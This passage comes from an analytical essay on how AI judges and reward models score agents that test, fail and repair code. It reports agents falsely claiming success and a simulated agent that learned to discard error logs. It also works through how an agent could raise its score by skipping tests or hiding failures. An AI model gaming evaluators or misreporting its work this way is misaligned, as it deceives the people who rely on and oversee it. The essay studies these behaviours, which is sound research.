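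The possible penalty is much smaller for the untrained judge. Its *r* is 0.0035, so even if only one failed run in ten displayed a failure, it called at most 3.5% of the runs that displayed one failures. Unless visible failures were very rare in this collection, the judge passed almost all of them, so its verdicts can't have included a large penalty. A developer who used its probabilities instead might still find a difference.

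### When the agent fixes the bug

When an agent fails a test and then fixes the problem, the transcript contains both the failed test and the later pass. Instructions for judges often cover only the failure. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* instructs the judge to look for failures in the execution, but none of its five guidelines covers failures that the agent later fixed. A judge could reasonably ignore such a failure, since another guideline is to check whether the run completes the task.

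Some judges appear to err in the agent's favour. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agent runs, includes cases in which an agent has to recover from an error. Judges had trouble telling a useful correction from a blind retry, in which the agent repeats the call that just failed, and they tended to reward any retry, even one that could not work. This fits a wider tendency of judges to treat long action sequences as success. It also complicates the claim about revealed failures, because an agent that ran the leap-day test three times without changing its code might get credit for persistence.

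This finding concerns weak attempts at recovery and does not show that judges score a genuine repair as highly as a clean run. Run length may also affect the scores. In the same benchmark, judges' accuracy was fairly stable on runs shorter than about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but fell sharply on runs longer than 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. A repaired run is usually longer than a clean one, so a judge may be less reliable on it regardless of how the judge treats errors.

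*When to Intervene?* (2026) examines agents that recover from their own errors. Agents finished the task more often when they recovered completely, but when they recovered only partly, they did about as well as when they did not recover at all. To score a repaired run accurately, a judge therefore needs to find out whether the repair was complete. A passing test is good evidence of this for the point it covers.

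The same work reports that, across 613 pairs of an earlier and a later error in the same task, agents recovered from the later error 56.8% of the time. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when the types differed. An agent that has fixed one bug may therefore be likely to fix a similar one, but the fix is weaker evidence about how it handles other bugs. To set a fair repair penalty, a judge would need a comparison of repaired runs with runs that had no errors, which these figures don't provide.

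### Labels that stop at the first error

Research on mathematical reasoning has examined corrected errors in more detail. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Developers train it on solutions whose steps are labelled, and the choice of labels determines whether a solution can recover its score after correcting an error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the common rule formally. Let *τ*<sub>:*t*</sub> be the first *t* steps of a solution, and let *y* be 1 if those steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. Then

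$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \geq y(\tau_{:t})$$

Once the label becomes 1, it stays at 1. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct, however well it ends.

Suppose a model has to work out which day of the year 1 March 2024 is, and it first forgets that 2024 is a leap year and then corrects itself. The second column of labels in the table follows the rules in *Beyond the First Error* (2025).

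| Step | First-error labels | Labels that allow for correction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 has 28 days | Wrong | Wrong |
| January and February together have 59 days | Wrong | Wrong |
| But 2024 is a leap year, so the total is 60 | Wrong | Correct |
| So 1 March is day 61 | Wrong | Correct |

The first-error label on the third step is literally true, because the solution up to that point contains an error. It becomes misleading when a reward model uses it to score the third step itself. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis by considering only solutions without self-correction, and they say that a simple transformation extends their method to the rest. The problem matters for them because they train on whether the final answer is right, and the solution in the table is correct by that standard but incorrect under the first-error rule.

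First-error labels remain in use. ProcessBench, a standard test for these models, asks for the first wrong step or a statement that there is none, so recognising a later correction doesn't improve a model's score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses this test and takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes it as a strength that its model's reward drops at the first error and stays low over the incorrect steps that follow. A low reward is right for incorrect steps, but the paper's example doesn't show how the model would score steps after a successful repair.

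*Beyond the First Error* counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, reach similar labels in a different way. For a solution with the right answer, their evaluating model looks for a step that acknowledges a mistake, then traces the mistake to its origin and checks the steps in between. It counts the acknowledging step as correct, because the researchers do not want training to discourage self-correction.

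He and colleagues then group neighbouring steps with the same label. In a solution with the right answer, each correct group earns +*r* and each incorrect group −*r*. The leap-year solution has one incorrect group followed by one correct group, so its rewards add up to zero. A solution with no errors earns +*r*, so the repair penalty is *r*. *r* is larger when the model solves the problem in a larger share of its attempts. On a problem the model usually gets wrong, mistakes on the way to a right answer therefore reduce the reward only slightly, which leaves room for trial and error.

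### Relabelling a step that was later corrected

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, errors in automatic step labels. Human labels are expensive, so developers often label a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. Xie and colleagues use eight continuations and label the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer, so a false step can be labelled correct. For example, if seven continuations from "February 2024 has 28 days" answer 60, but the eighth accounts for the leap year and gives the right answer, 61, the step counts as correct.

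To fix this, they have a language model check whether a successful continuation reached its answer by correcting the step in question. If it did, they count the continuation as unsuccessful for that step. In the example, no successful continuation remains, so the step about February is now labelled wrong.

The new labels agree better with human ones. On a test set of solutions that people had labelled step by step, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing the continuations, the labels' accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.521 to 0.685. Xie and colleagues' method doesn't penalise self-correction, because it lowers the label of the faulty step and leaves the label of the correction unchanged. This makes the labels more accurate, since the faulty step was false.

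A repaired solution can still score lower than a clean one when a developer combines the step scores into one number. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 to a wrong step and 0.95 to a correct one. A clean four-step solution averages 0.95. The leap-year solution averages 0.525 if the scores reflect the correction and 0.10 if they follow first-error labels, so the repair penalty is 0.425 or 0.85. If the developer takes the lowest step score instead of the average, the penalty is 0.85 with either set of labels. Xie and colleagues list reward models that use each method.

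These results come from mathematics, where a wrong step is a false statement. In an agent's run, the wrong step is the edit that always gives February 28 days, and the leap-day test that exposes it is a good step. Perfect first-error labels would mark the same edit as wrong in the untested and failed-test runs, so the revealed-failure penalty would be zero. They would also mark the repaired run as wrong to the end, making the repair penalty as large as possible. A real reward model can miss the faulty edit, and is more likely to spot it when a failing test points to it.

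A judge that scores each step without hindsight can avoid that difference for the edit itself. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgements on agent steps, the judge is given only the step and the information the agent had at the time, and decides whether the step contains an error. Such a judge would score the edit to the date parser without seeing whether the agent later runs the leap-day test, so its verdict on the edit can't depend on that. It can still mark the agent down later if the agent sees the failure and stops.

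### A penalty that needs no judge

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, describe an "error-recovery penalty" in the training of agents. It resembles a repair penalty, but there is no judge involved. Their agents analyse satellite images by writing code that calls specialised tools, and a fixed rule computes the reward for each run:

$$R = \begin{cases} 10 - 0.1\,T - 0.25\,E & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ -1 + \text{credit for progress} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

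*T* is the number of turns the agent took, and *E* is the number of errors, such as code that crashed or a repeated call. The credit for progress is at most 1.45, so every wrong answer scores far below a typical correct one.

Training does not use *R* directly. The agent attempts each task 12 times, and the procedure compares every run with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

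The procedure makes the actions in a run more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. A repaired run with ten turns and two errors, for example, gets a reward of 8.5. If six runs in the group are like this and the other six succeed in six turns without errors, for a reward of 9.4 each, the repaired runs get an *A* of −1. If the other six fail and get −1 each, the repaired runs get an *A* of +1 for the same reward of 8.5.

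Training applies the same value of *A* to every turn of the run, so when *A* is negative, training discourages the turns that fixed the problem along with the turns that caused it. Ouyang and colleagues call this the error-recovery penalty, and they worry that an agent will learn to give up after an error.

The rule deducts reward for errors, but the repaired runs would fall below the average even without that deduction, because they are longer. In the first group, errors account for 0.5 of the 0.9 difference in reward and the extra turns for the other 0.4. A judge's repair penalty arises earlier, in the score itself. In a system such as SWE-TRACE, where a rubric score is part of the reward, a judge that marked repairs down could lower the reward, and the comparison within the group would then penalise the turns that made the repairs.

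When a successful run has a negative *A*, Ouyang and colleagues set *A* to zero for the turns that follow the last error and help to complete the task. When a successful run has a positive *A*, they set it to zero for the turns that contain errors, so that training doesn't encourage the mistakes. The change doesn't protect repairs made before the last error. Their smaller agent's accuracy on 176 held-out tasks rose from 41.5% to 65.9% over the whole reinforcement-learning stage, of which this change is only one part.

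In the four date-parser runs, the same reward rule would count an error if the leap-day test crashed with an exception, even though running the test was the right thing to do. A repaired run would then lose 0.25 for the error and 0.1 for each extra turn. The untested and failed-test runs would both fall under the rule's second line, which doesn't deduct for errors, so with equal progress they would earn the same reward. The revealed-failure penalty would be zero because the rule uses the correct answer, not the agent's test, to detect that the code is wrong. A transcript-reading judge doesn't have that answer, so the agent's own test may be its clearest evidence of the bug.

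## How the agent's own account changes the score

If the leap-day test fails and the agent writes "all done" in its final report, the error message earlier in the transcript contradicts the report. An agent that never ran the test can write the same words without contradicting anything in its transcript. So a judge that rewards confident reports may favour the untested run even if it pays little attention to the error message.

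The wording can therefore add to the revealed-failure penalty. Suppose a judge gives 0.70 to an untested run that ends with "all done", 0.30 to a failed-test run that ends with the same words, and 0.05 to a failed-test run that ends with "leap days still fail". The code is identical in all three. For an agent that reports the failure honestly, the penalty is

$$\underbrace{0.70 - 0.05}_{\text{penalty}} = \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.30)}_{\text{failed test in transcript}} + \underbrace{(0.30 - 0.05)}_{\text{admission in report}}$$

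In this made-up case, the error message costs the agent 0.40 and the admission costs a further 0.25.

### Claims that the environment contradicts

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have failed. A run is a "false success" if the agent claims to have finished but the environment's final state shows that it hasn't.

One of the two benchmarks, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program compares the final state with the one the task requires. Of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching their closing messages for certain phrases. A run was a false success if the message contained words like "has been processed" (616 runs), and an "honest failure" if the agent said it was unable to do something or transferred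 the customer to a person (753). Runs with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous (361). In a check of 200 runs, human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording, and automated tests check the final state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs never record "fail", so Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded no status. The agent had claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 remaining failures, or 75.8%. This figure covers only two agent designs running older models such as GPT-4o.

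### How well judges detect a false success

Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. These answers convert into a failure score, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.1, and "not completed" with confidence 0.9 becomes 0.9.

The study measures detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

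$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

The measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It resembles the win rate Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes, except that the two runs can come from different tasks.

No judge did well. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on the full transcripts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576. The best result in the study was 0.640, which Sonnet reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Removing the message also raised the scores of three of the other four judges, though most of the gains were small. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions, raised its score only to 0.632.

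Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn from labelled runs which ones go with false success. On tasks outside their training data, they scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench. On AppWorld, where their input was only the sequence of calls to the apps, they scored 0.95. But their labelled runs came from the same benchmark they were tested on, while the judges had no such examples. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70.

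Advani also reports that a classifier which flags 10% of runs catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures are a fairer guide because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

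### What an admission costs

Another comparison in the study bears more directly on the revealed-failure penalty. It compares false successes with honest failures, so the agent failed in both groups. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, which means that the judge considered the honest failure more of a failure than the false success in at least 70% of pairs. Advani also compared average failure scores for three judges. Scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with the language of honest failure than for runs with confident claims.

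As in the date-parser example, the honest runs did fail, so the error is in the lenient scores for the runs that look better. Still, a developer who used one of these judges to choose between two failed runs would usually get the one with the false report.

Advani concludes that the judges rely on confident closing language. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was still no higher than 0.30 with two of the five prompts, one that left out the closing message and another that left out everything the agent had written. The judges must have responded to something else as well, perhaps a tool error or a transfer to a human agent. They would then be reacting to visible evidence, much as they would to a failed test. The result could also come from a difference in the tasks, since an agent may be more likely to admit failure when the request is plainly impossible.

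A smaller experiment changed only the agent's closing message. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. In one case, the agent had said it couldn't process a refund without manual approval, and the new message told the customer that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 runs whose original message explicitly admitted failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each reversed their verdict on 11, or 24%.

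This is the closest available estimate of the second term in the equation above, the penalty for the admission itself. With only 45 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. The judges kept their verdict in about three-quarters of the runs, so a false report often fails to hide what the transcript shows. The experiment also compares an admission with a lie, whereas an agent that skipped the leap-day test and writes "all done" may believe it.

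### Longer runs can look more successful

The AppWorld agents write no closing message, so their judges had no confident language to rely on. The judges saw only the names of the calls each agent made, in order. Advani gave three judges 200 of these runs, half false successes and half honest failures. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, with a prompt stating that an agent can't complete a task that requires changes by only reading data.

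The 0.54 doesn't show whether these judges can tell failed runs from successful ones, because every run in the set had failed. A judge that correctly gave them all the same high failure score would get exactly 0.5.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took longer, more complex sequences of calls as a sign of success. If so, that tendency would work against the penalty for revealed failures, because running the leap-day test adds a step and repairing the code adds several more. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reported a similar tendency to reward long action sequences.

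The evidence for this on AppWorld is thin, however. The study doesn't report how scores changed with length, and neither group's runs were consistently longer. False successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37 on the easiest tasks, but 51 and 34 on the hardest. A judge that preferred longer runs would have favoured honest failures on the easy tasks and false successes on the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.37, so overall it clearly favoured the false successes. One possible reason is that honest failures often contained repeated attempts at the same action, such as placing an order two or three times, which may look like a sign of trouble.

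The judges also couldn't see what the calls returned, so a leap-day test would have looked to them like one more piece of work. A full transcript would also show the test's error message, and the penalty for the error could offset any credit for effort.

### The cost of expressing doubt

An agent that hasn't run the leap-day test could write "this should work, but I haven't tried leap days". The benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measures how hedges like this affect a judge's verdict. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had marked as correct or incorrect, and made versions with phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident". Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct. Because the judge could compare the answer with the reference, how sure the answer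 sounded should have made little difference.

The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No marker | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o's verdicts on these answers were 19 points less accurate when the answers were hedged, while confident phrases gave no advantage over plain ones. People who marked a sample of 100 answers were right 87.3% of the time on the plain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. Some of the judges' rejections are defensible, because a few of the hedges, such as "I don't know", come close to withdrawing the answer. But the people saw hedges from the same list, and their accuracy barely changed.

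The effect can be large enough to change which model wins a comparison. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Asking this judge to reason before giving its verdict had mixed results. On pairs with one correct answer, hedging the correct answer lowered the judge's accuracy by 16.5 points without reasoning and 7.7 points with it. When the judge marked GPT-4's correct answers one at a time, hedging lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points without reasoning and 13.6 points with it.

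Later judges still mark hedged text down, at least when they review research papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a confident and a cautious style without changing their scientific content. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. The reviewing models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistently favoured the confident versions. The cautious versions scored somewhat lower on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, so the rewriting may have weakened a few claims as well as the tone. They also contained far more hedging than a normal paper or an agent's final report with one honest caveat.

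Newer judges don't seem much steadier in other respects either. In the twelve tests of bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant changes altered 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, against 8.7 for GPT-4o. The penalty for hedging probably varies between judges, though. The 21 judges compared in *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) often agreed about which response had more of a given quality but weighted that quality differently.

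Reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model that can do the task should rank four kinds of answer:

$$r(C) \geq r(C{+}U) \geq r(I{+}U) \geq r(I)$$

All the reward models tested scored a wrong answer higher without an expression of uncertainty than with one, although the hedged answer should score higher. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. If they treated reports on broken code in the same way, they would score "all done" higher than "this should work, but I haven't tried leap days".

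The bias may come from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research that found that human raters in preference datasets mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. The people in the question-answering study didn't show this bias, perhaps because they could see the reference answer.

A penalty for doubt falls mainly on an agent that skipped the leap-day test and honestly says so. An agent that ran the test and saw it fail can report the failure without hedging. If the judge marks down the hedge, the skipped-test run's score moves closer to the failed-test run's, and the revealed-failure penalty shrinks. But the agent that skipped the test can avoid the loss by leaving out the caveat, and nothing in its transcript will show the judge that leap days fail. An agent whose test passed can also sound confident, with good reason.

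### A verifier that reads the agent's thoughts

Many agents describe their work both in the final report and in the thoughts they write down between steps. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that this stated reasoning can sway judges.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, examined how much a trained judge of coding agents depends on such text. They trained a model to read the task, the agent's trajectory and its final code changes, and then to answer YES or NO to whether the changes were correct. The score is

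$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software issues. An agent attempted each issue 26 times, and the verifier chose the attempt it scored highest. It chose a correct attempt on 42.8% of the issues with the full input and 37.6% with only the final code changes, although those changes alone determine whether the code works. A third version, apparently trained without the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%.

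The verifier chose slightly better overall with the agent's thoughts, but most of the benefit of the trajectory remained without them. The verifier was therefore also using something else, which may well have included the output of the agent's own tests. These results support a weaker claim than Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier relies heavily on the thoughts.

The agent's account can still mislead the verifier in particular cases. For one incorrect attempt that the verifier accepted, the researchers ranked passages by the attention weight the model gave them. The top two were a list of the agent's accomplishments, including a claim that it had handled edge cases, and a passage that began with a claim that the fix worked. This is a single example, and attention weights are only a rough guide to why a model gives an answer. But an agent whose leap-day test has just failed is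 less likely to write such passages than one that never ran the test.

### Admitted failures and unknown failures

Most of these experiments measure how far a judge trusts a claim. Measuring the revealed-failure penalty instead requires comparing how a judge scores the same failure when the agent found and admitted it with how it scores that failure when the agent doesn't know about it.

Advani's false successes include cases where the agent ignored an error and cases where it never checked. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which checks agents' claims of success by grading the runs again, notes that this can prove a report false without proving that the agent knew it was false. If judges are lenient mainly towards agents that never checked, that supports the claim that judges penalise revealed failures more. If they are just as lenient towards agents that saw an error and claimed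 success anyway, a confident report can outweigh the visible evidence, and an agent willing to lie could escape much of the penalty.

The honest failures are also a poor match for a failed test. Many are refusals or transfers to a person, and ending with a question such as "shall I proceed?" is enough to put a run in this group. An agent that stops to ask permission may have left the work undone, whereas an agent whose test failed has delivered exactly the same code as one that never ran the test.

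*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) comes nearer to measuring how much an admission lowers a score, though not for agents. The researchers gave models a misleading cue, such as an argument for a particular answer, and collected responses in which the model had changed its answer because of it. GPT-4o scored the responses for how well they followed instructions, and preferred those in which the model didn't admit the cue's influence 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the cues came with an instruction not to be biased by them. A model that admitted the influence therefore also revealed that it had disobeyed, which gave GPT-4o a legitimate reason to mark the response down. An agent's admission that "leap days still fail" also gives the judge a legitimate reason to mark the work down, because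 it shows that the code is broken as well as that the agent is honest.

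## When score differences make skipping a test pay

A judge can score failed tests far below untested work without giving an agent any reason to avoid testing. An agent that skips the leap-day test avoids the low score for a failure but gives up the higher score for a pass. Whether skipping raises its expected score depends on how far each of those scores is from the score for untested work, and on how likely the test is to pass.

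### A judge that scores by probability

Suppose the agent's date parser is correct with probability 0.70. The agent can run a test that catches a defect 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on correct code 5% of the time. All numbers in this example are invented. If the agent tests in 1,000 runs, the expected results are as follows.

| Result | Code works | Code is defective | Total | Share that works |
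|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 665 | 60 | 725 | 0.92 |
| Test fails | 35 | 240 | 275 | 0.13 |

The judge scores each run by the probability that the code works, and it has only the test result to go on. It therefore gives about 0.92 after a pass, 0.13 after a failure and 0.70 to an untested run. If the agent never repairs anything, testing earns an average of

$$0.725 \times 0.917 + 0.275 \times 0.127 = 0.70$$

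Testing and skipping the test give the same average score, even though the revealed-failure penalty is 0.57. A pass adds only 0.22 to the untested score, but passes are 2.6 times as common as failures, so the gains and losses cancel. This would happen with any other numbers too, as long as the scores are accurate, because a test sorts runs into passes and failures without changing how many of them work. The accurate scores for the two groups must therefore average out to the accurate score for all runs.

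### What repairs are worth

An agent that sees the leap-day test fail can try to fix the code. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time and the judge gives repaired runs 0.90. Testing is now worth

$$0.725 \times 0.917 + 0.275 \times (0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.127) \approx 0.83$$

When the judge gives repaired runs 0.90, skipping the test raises the agent's expected score only if untested runs get more than 0.83. If repaired runs get 0.50 instead, that threshold falls to about 0.76. The fall is modest because only 16.5% of tested runs end in a repair. If untested runs get 0.70, testing gives the higher expected score in both cases. If the judge overrates untested runs at 0.80, skipping gives the higher expected score only when repaired runs get 0.50.

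In general, let *p* be the agent's chance of passing the test and *ρ* its chance of repairing the code after a failure. Let *S<sub>U</sub>*, *S<sub>P</sub>*, *S<sub>R</sub>* and *S<sub>F</sub>* be the average scores of untested, passed, repaired and failed-test runs. Skipping pays when

$$S_U > p\,S_P + (1-p)\,[\rho\,S_R + (1-\rho)\,S_F]$$

or, after rearranging,

$$(1-p)\,[\rho\,(S_U - S_R) + (1-\rho)\,(S_U - S_F)] > p\,(S_P - S_U)$$

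The left side is the agent's expected loss from a failed test, and the right side is its expected gain from a pass. The revealed-failure penalty affects only the left side. Measuring that penalty alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge discourages testing, which also depends on how much credit a pass earns. Any deduction for running the test, such as a penalty for each extra step, is subtracted from the right side of both inequalities.

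### Turning a probability into a verdict

Many judges return only success or failure. Suppose the judge in the example keeps its accurate estimates but returns "success" whenever the probability is above one half. Every untested run is then judged a success, because its probability is 0.70. Tested runs are judged successes 72.5% of the time without repairs, and 89% of the time with repairs that the judge scores at 0.90. Rounding alone therefore gives untested runs a higher success rate than tested ones, with or without repairs.

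Ranking has the opposite effect here. If a developer generates one tested run and one untested run and submits the one with the higher score, the tested run is submitted 72.5% of the time, because a run that passes its test scores higher than the untested run's 0.70. A run that fails its test scores lower, whether it gets 0.13 or 0.60. The same judge can therefore encourage or discourage testing, depending on how the developer uses its scores.

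### Why only differences matter in training

When people or judges compare two runs, the comparison reveals only how far apart they are. In the model Lang and colleagues use, an evaluator prefers one run to another with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

*G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are the values the evaluator expects the runs to have, *β* sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better one, and *σ* is a function that converts any number to a probability. Adding the same amount to both values does not change *P*.

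Training on scores works in a similar way when it compares several attempts at the same task. Ouyang and colleagues train their satellite-image agents with a procedure that subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a judge that is equally generous to every run has the same effect on training as a strict one.

If half of 80 attempts at the date parser are tested, 29 of those 40 might pass and 11 fail. The untested runs score 0.70, which is also the group average, so training leaves them alone. It encourages the 29 passes and discourages the 11 failures, and these effects cancel, so training has no net effect on testing. If the judge adds 0.05 only to the untested runs, the group average rises to 0.725. The untested runs are then above average and the tested runs are below it on average, so training starts to discourage testing.

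Comparing attempts at the same task also keeps the task's difficulty from counting against agents that tested. But if none of the attempts includes a test, the comparison can't teach an agent to test, because the group has no example of how an attempt with a test would have scored.

### An agent that has reason to doubt its code

Two attempts at the same task can still differ in how likely the code is to work, and the agent may have better information about this than the judge. It may have guessed how a library behaves, for example, or left a branch half finished. Suppose the agent puts the chance that its parser is correct at 0.40, while the judge still gives untested runs 0.70. The chance of passing the test falls to 0.50, and without repairs testing is worth

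$$0.50 \times 0.917 + 0.50 \times 0.127 \approx 0.52$$

The agent gains 0.18 by skipping the test, even though the judge's scores are accurate on average across all runs. An agent that puts the chance at 0.90 would get about 0.82 by testing, so it should test. Without repairs, the threshold is the judge's own estimate of 0.70, and an agent with less confidence than that does better to skip the test.

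The table shows what testing is worth to each agent. Repairs succeed 60% of the time, and the judge gives 0.70 for skipping throughout.

| Agent's own estimate | No repairs | Repaired runs score 0.90 | Repaired runs score 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The repair penalty matters most to the doubtful agent. If repairs earn nearly full credit, the agent should test despite its doubts, because a failure gives it a chance to fix the code. If the judge marks repairs down to 0.50, the agent should skip the test. The agent with average confidence should test in both cases.

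Training could produce the same behaviour even if the agent never does these calculations. This could happen if the agent tends to skip tests on the kinds of code that often fail, and those runs score higher than similar runs with tests.

### Inflation without a false statement

Lang and colleagues formally analyse training by evaluators who see only part of what happened. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. *J* is the average true value of the runs a policy produces, and *J*<sub>obs</sub> is their average apparent value. *E*⁺ is again a run's overestimation error. *E*⁻ is its underestimation error, the amount by which its apparent value falls short of its true value. A bar over either error symbol means the average across a policy's runs.

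A policy *π* shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it makes the evaluator overestimate more and also looks better:

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) > \bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It shows overjustification if it makes the evaluator underestimate less but produces less value:

$$\bar{E}^{-}(\pi) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

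They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan the next step. An agent that runs fifty redundant date tests to impress a judge would be doing much the same.

The main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Under this assumption, if training settles on a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any truly best policy that looks worse.

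The doubtful agent fits the definition of deceptive inflation. Let a run be worth 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent skips the test, 60% of its runs are defective and the judge overestimates each of those by 0.70, for an average of 0.42 across all runs. If it tests without repairing, the average overestimate is 0.17. Skipping also raises the apparent value from 0.52 to 0.70, so it meets both conditions of the definition. The agent qualifies even though it has made no false statement and hidden no result, because the definition depends on the evaluator's errors and on how good the runs look.

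### How suspicious an evaluator has to be

In Lang and colleagues' installation example, the agent can install the software and log any errors, install it and discard the errors, or skip the installation. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discards errors, so discarding them matters only when the installation fails. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator assigns probability *p*<sub>hide</sub> to a hidden failure and the rest to a skipped installation.

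Say that a skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5 and a hidden failure −6. A blank log then appears to be worth −6*p*<sub>hide</sub>. Hiding the error looks better than showing it when

$$-6\,p_{\text{hide}} > -5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p_{\text{hide}} < 0.83$$

With these values, an evaluator who thinks a blank log is as likely as not to conceal a failure is still not suspicious enough.

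In simulations by Lang and colleagues with *p*<sub>hide</sub> set to 0.5, ordinary training taught the agent to discard its errors. With *p*<sub>hide</sub> at 0.9 and one other setting also changed, the agent installed the software with normal logging. Across a wider range of settings, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where their theory predicted.

In the run with *p*<sub>hide</sub> at 0.9, heavy suspicion of silence stopped the agent from hiding errors but led to overjustification. The best choice was to skip the installation, but the agent attempted it anyway because a blank log looked worse than a likely failure.

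### Sellers who must publish their test results

Economists have studied a similar choice by sellers, who can usually test a product more easily than their customers can. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, asked when a seller would test a product and publish the result. They call their answer paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". A law that requires sellers to publish their test results can lead them not to test.

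Suppose products are equally likely to have a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and every seller has tested their product and can choose whether to publish the result. If buyers assume a silent seller's product is average, at 2.5, sellers with a 3 or a 4 do better to publish. The silent products are now 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 publish as well. Only the 1s stay silent, and buyers learn to read silence as the worst result. Economists call this unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, a 2026 paper that summarises the literature on voluntary disclosure, gives two conditions for it, free disclosure and buyers who know that the seller is informed.

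*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) describes Matthews and Postlewaite's model, in which a seller either takes a test that reveals everything, and can prove the result, or learns nothing. Testing is free, so a silent seller can't claim that it cost too much. Buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish.

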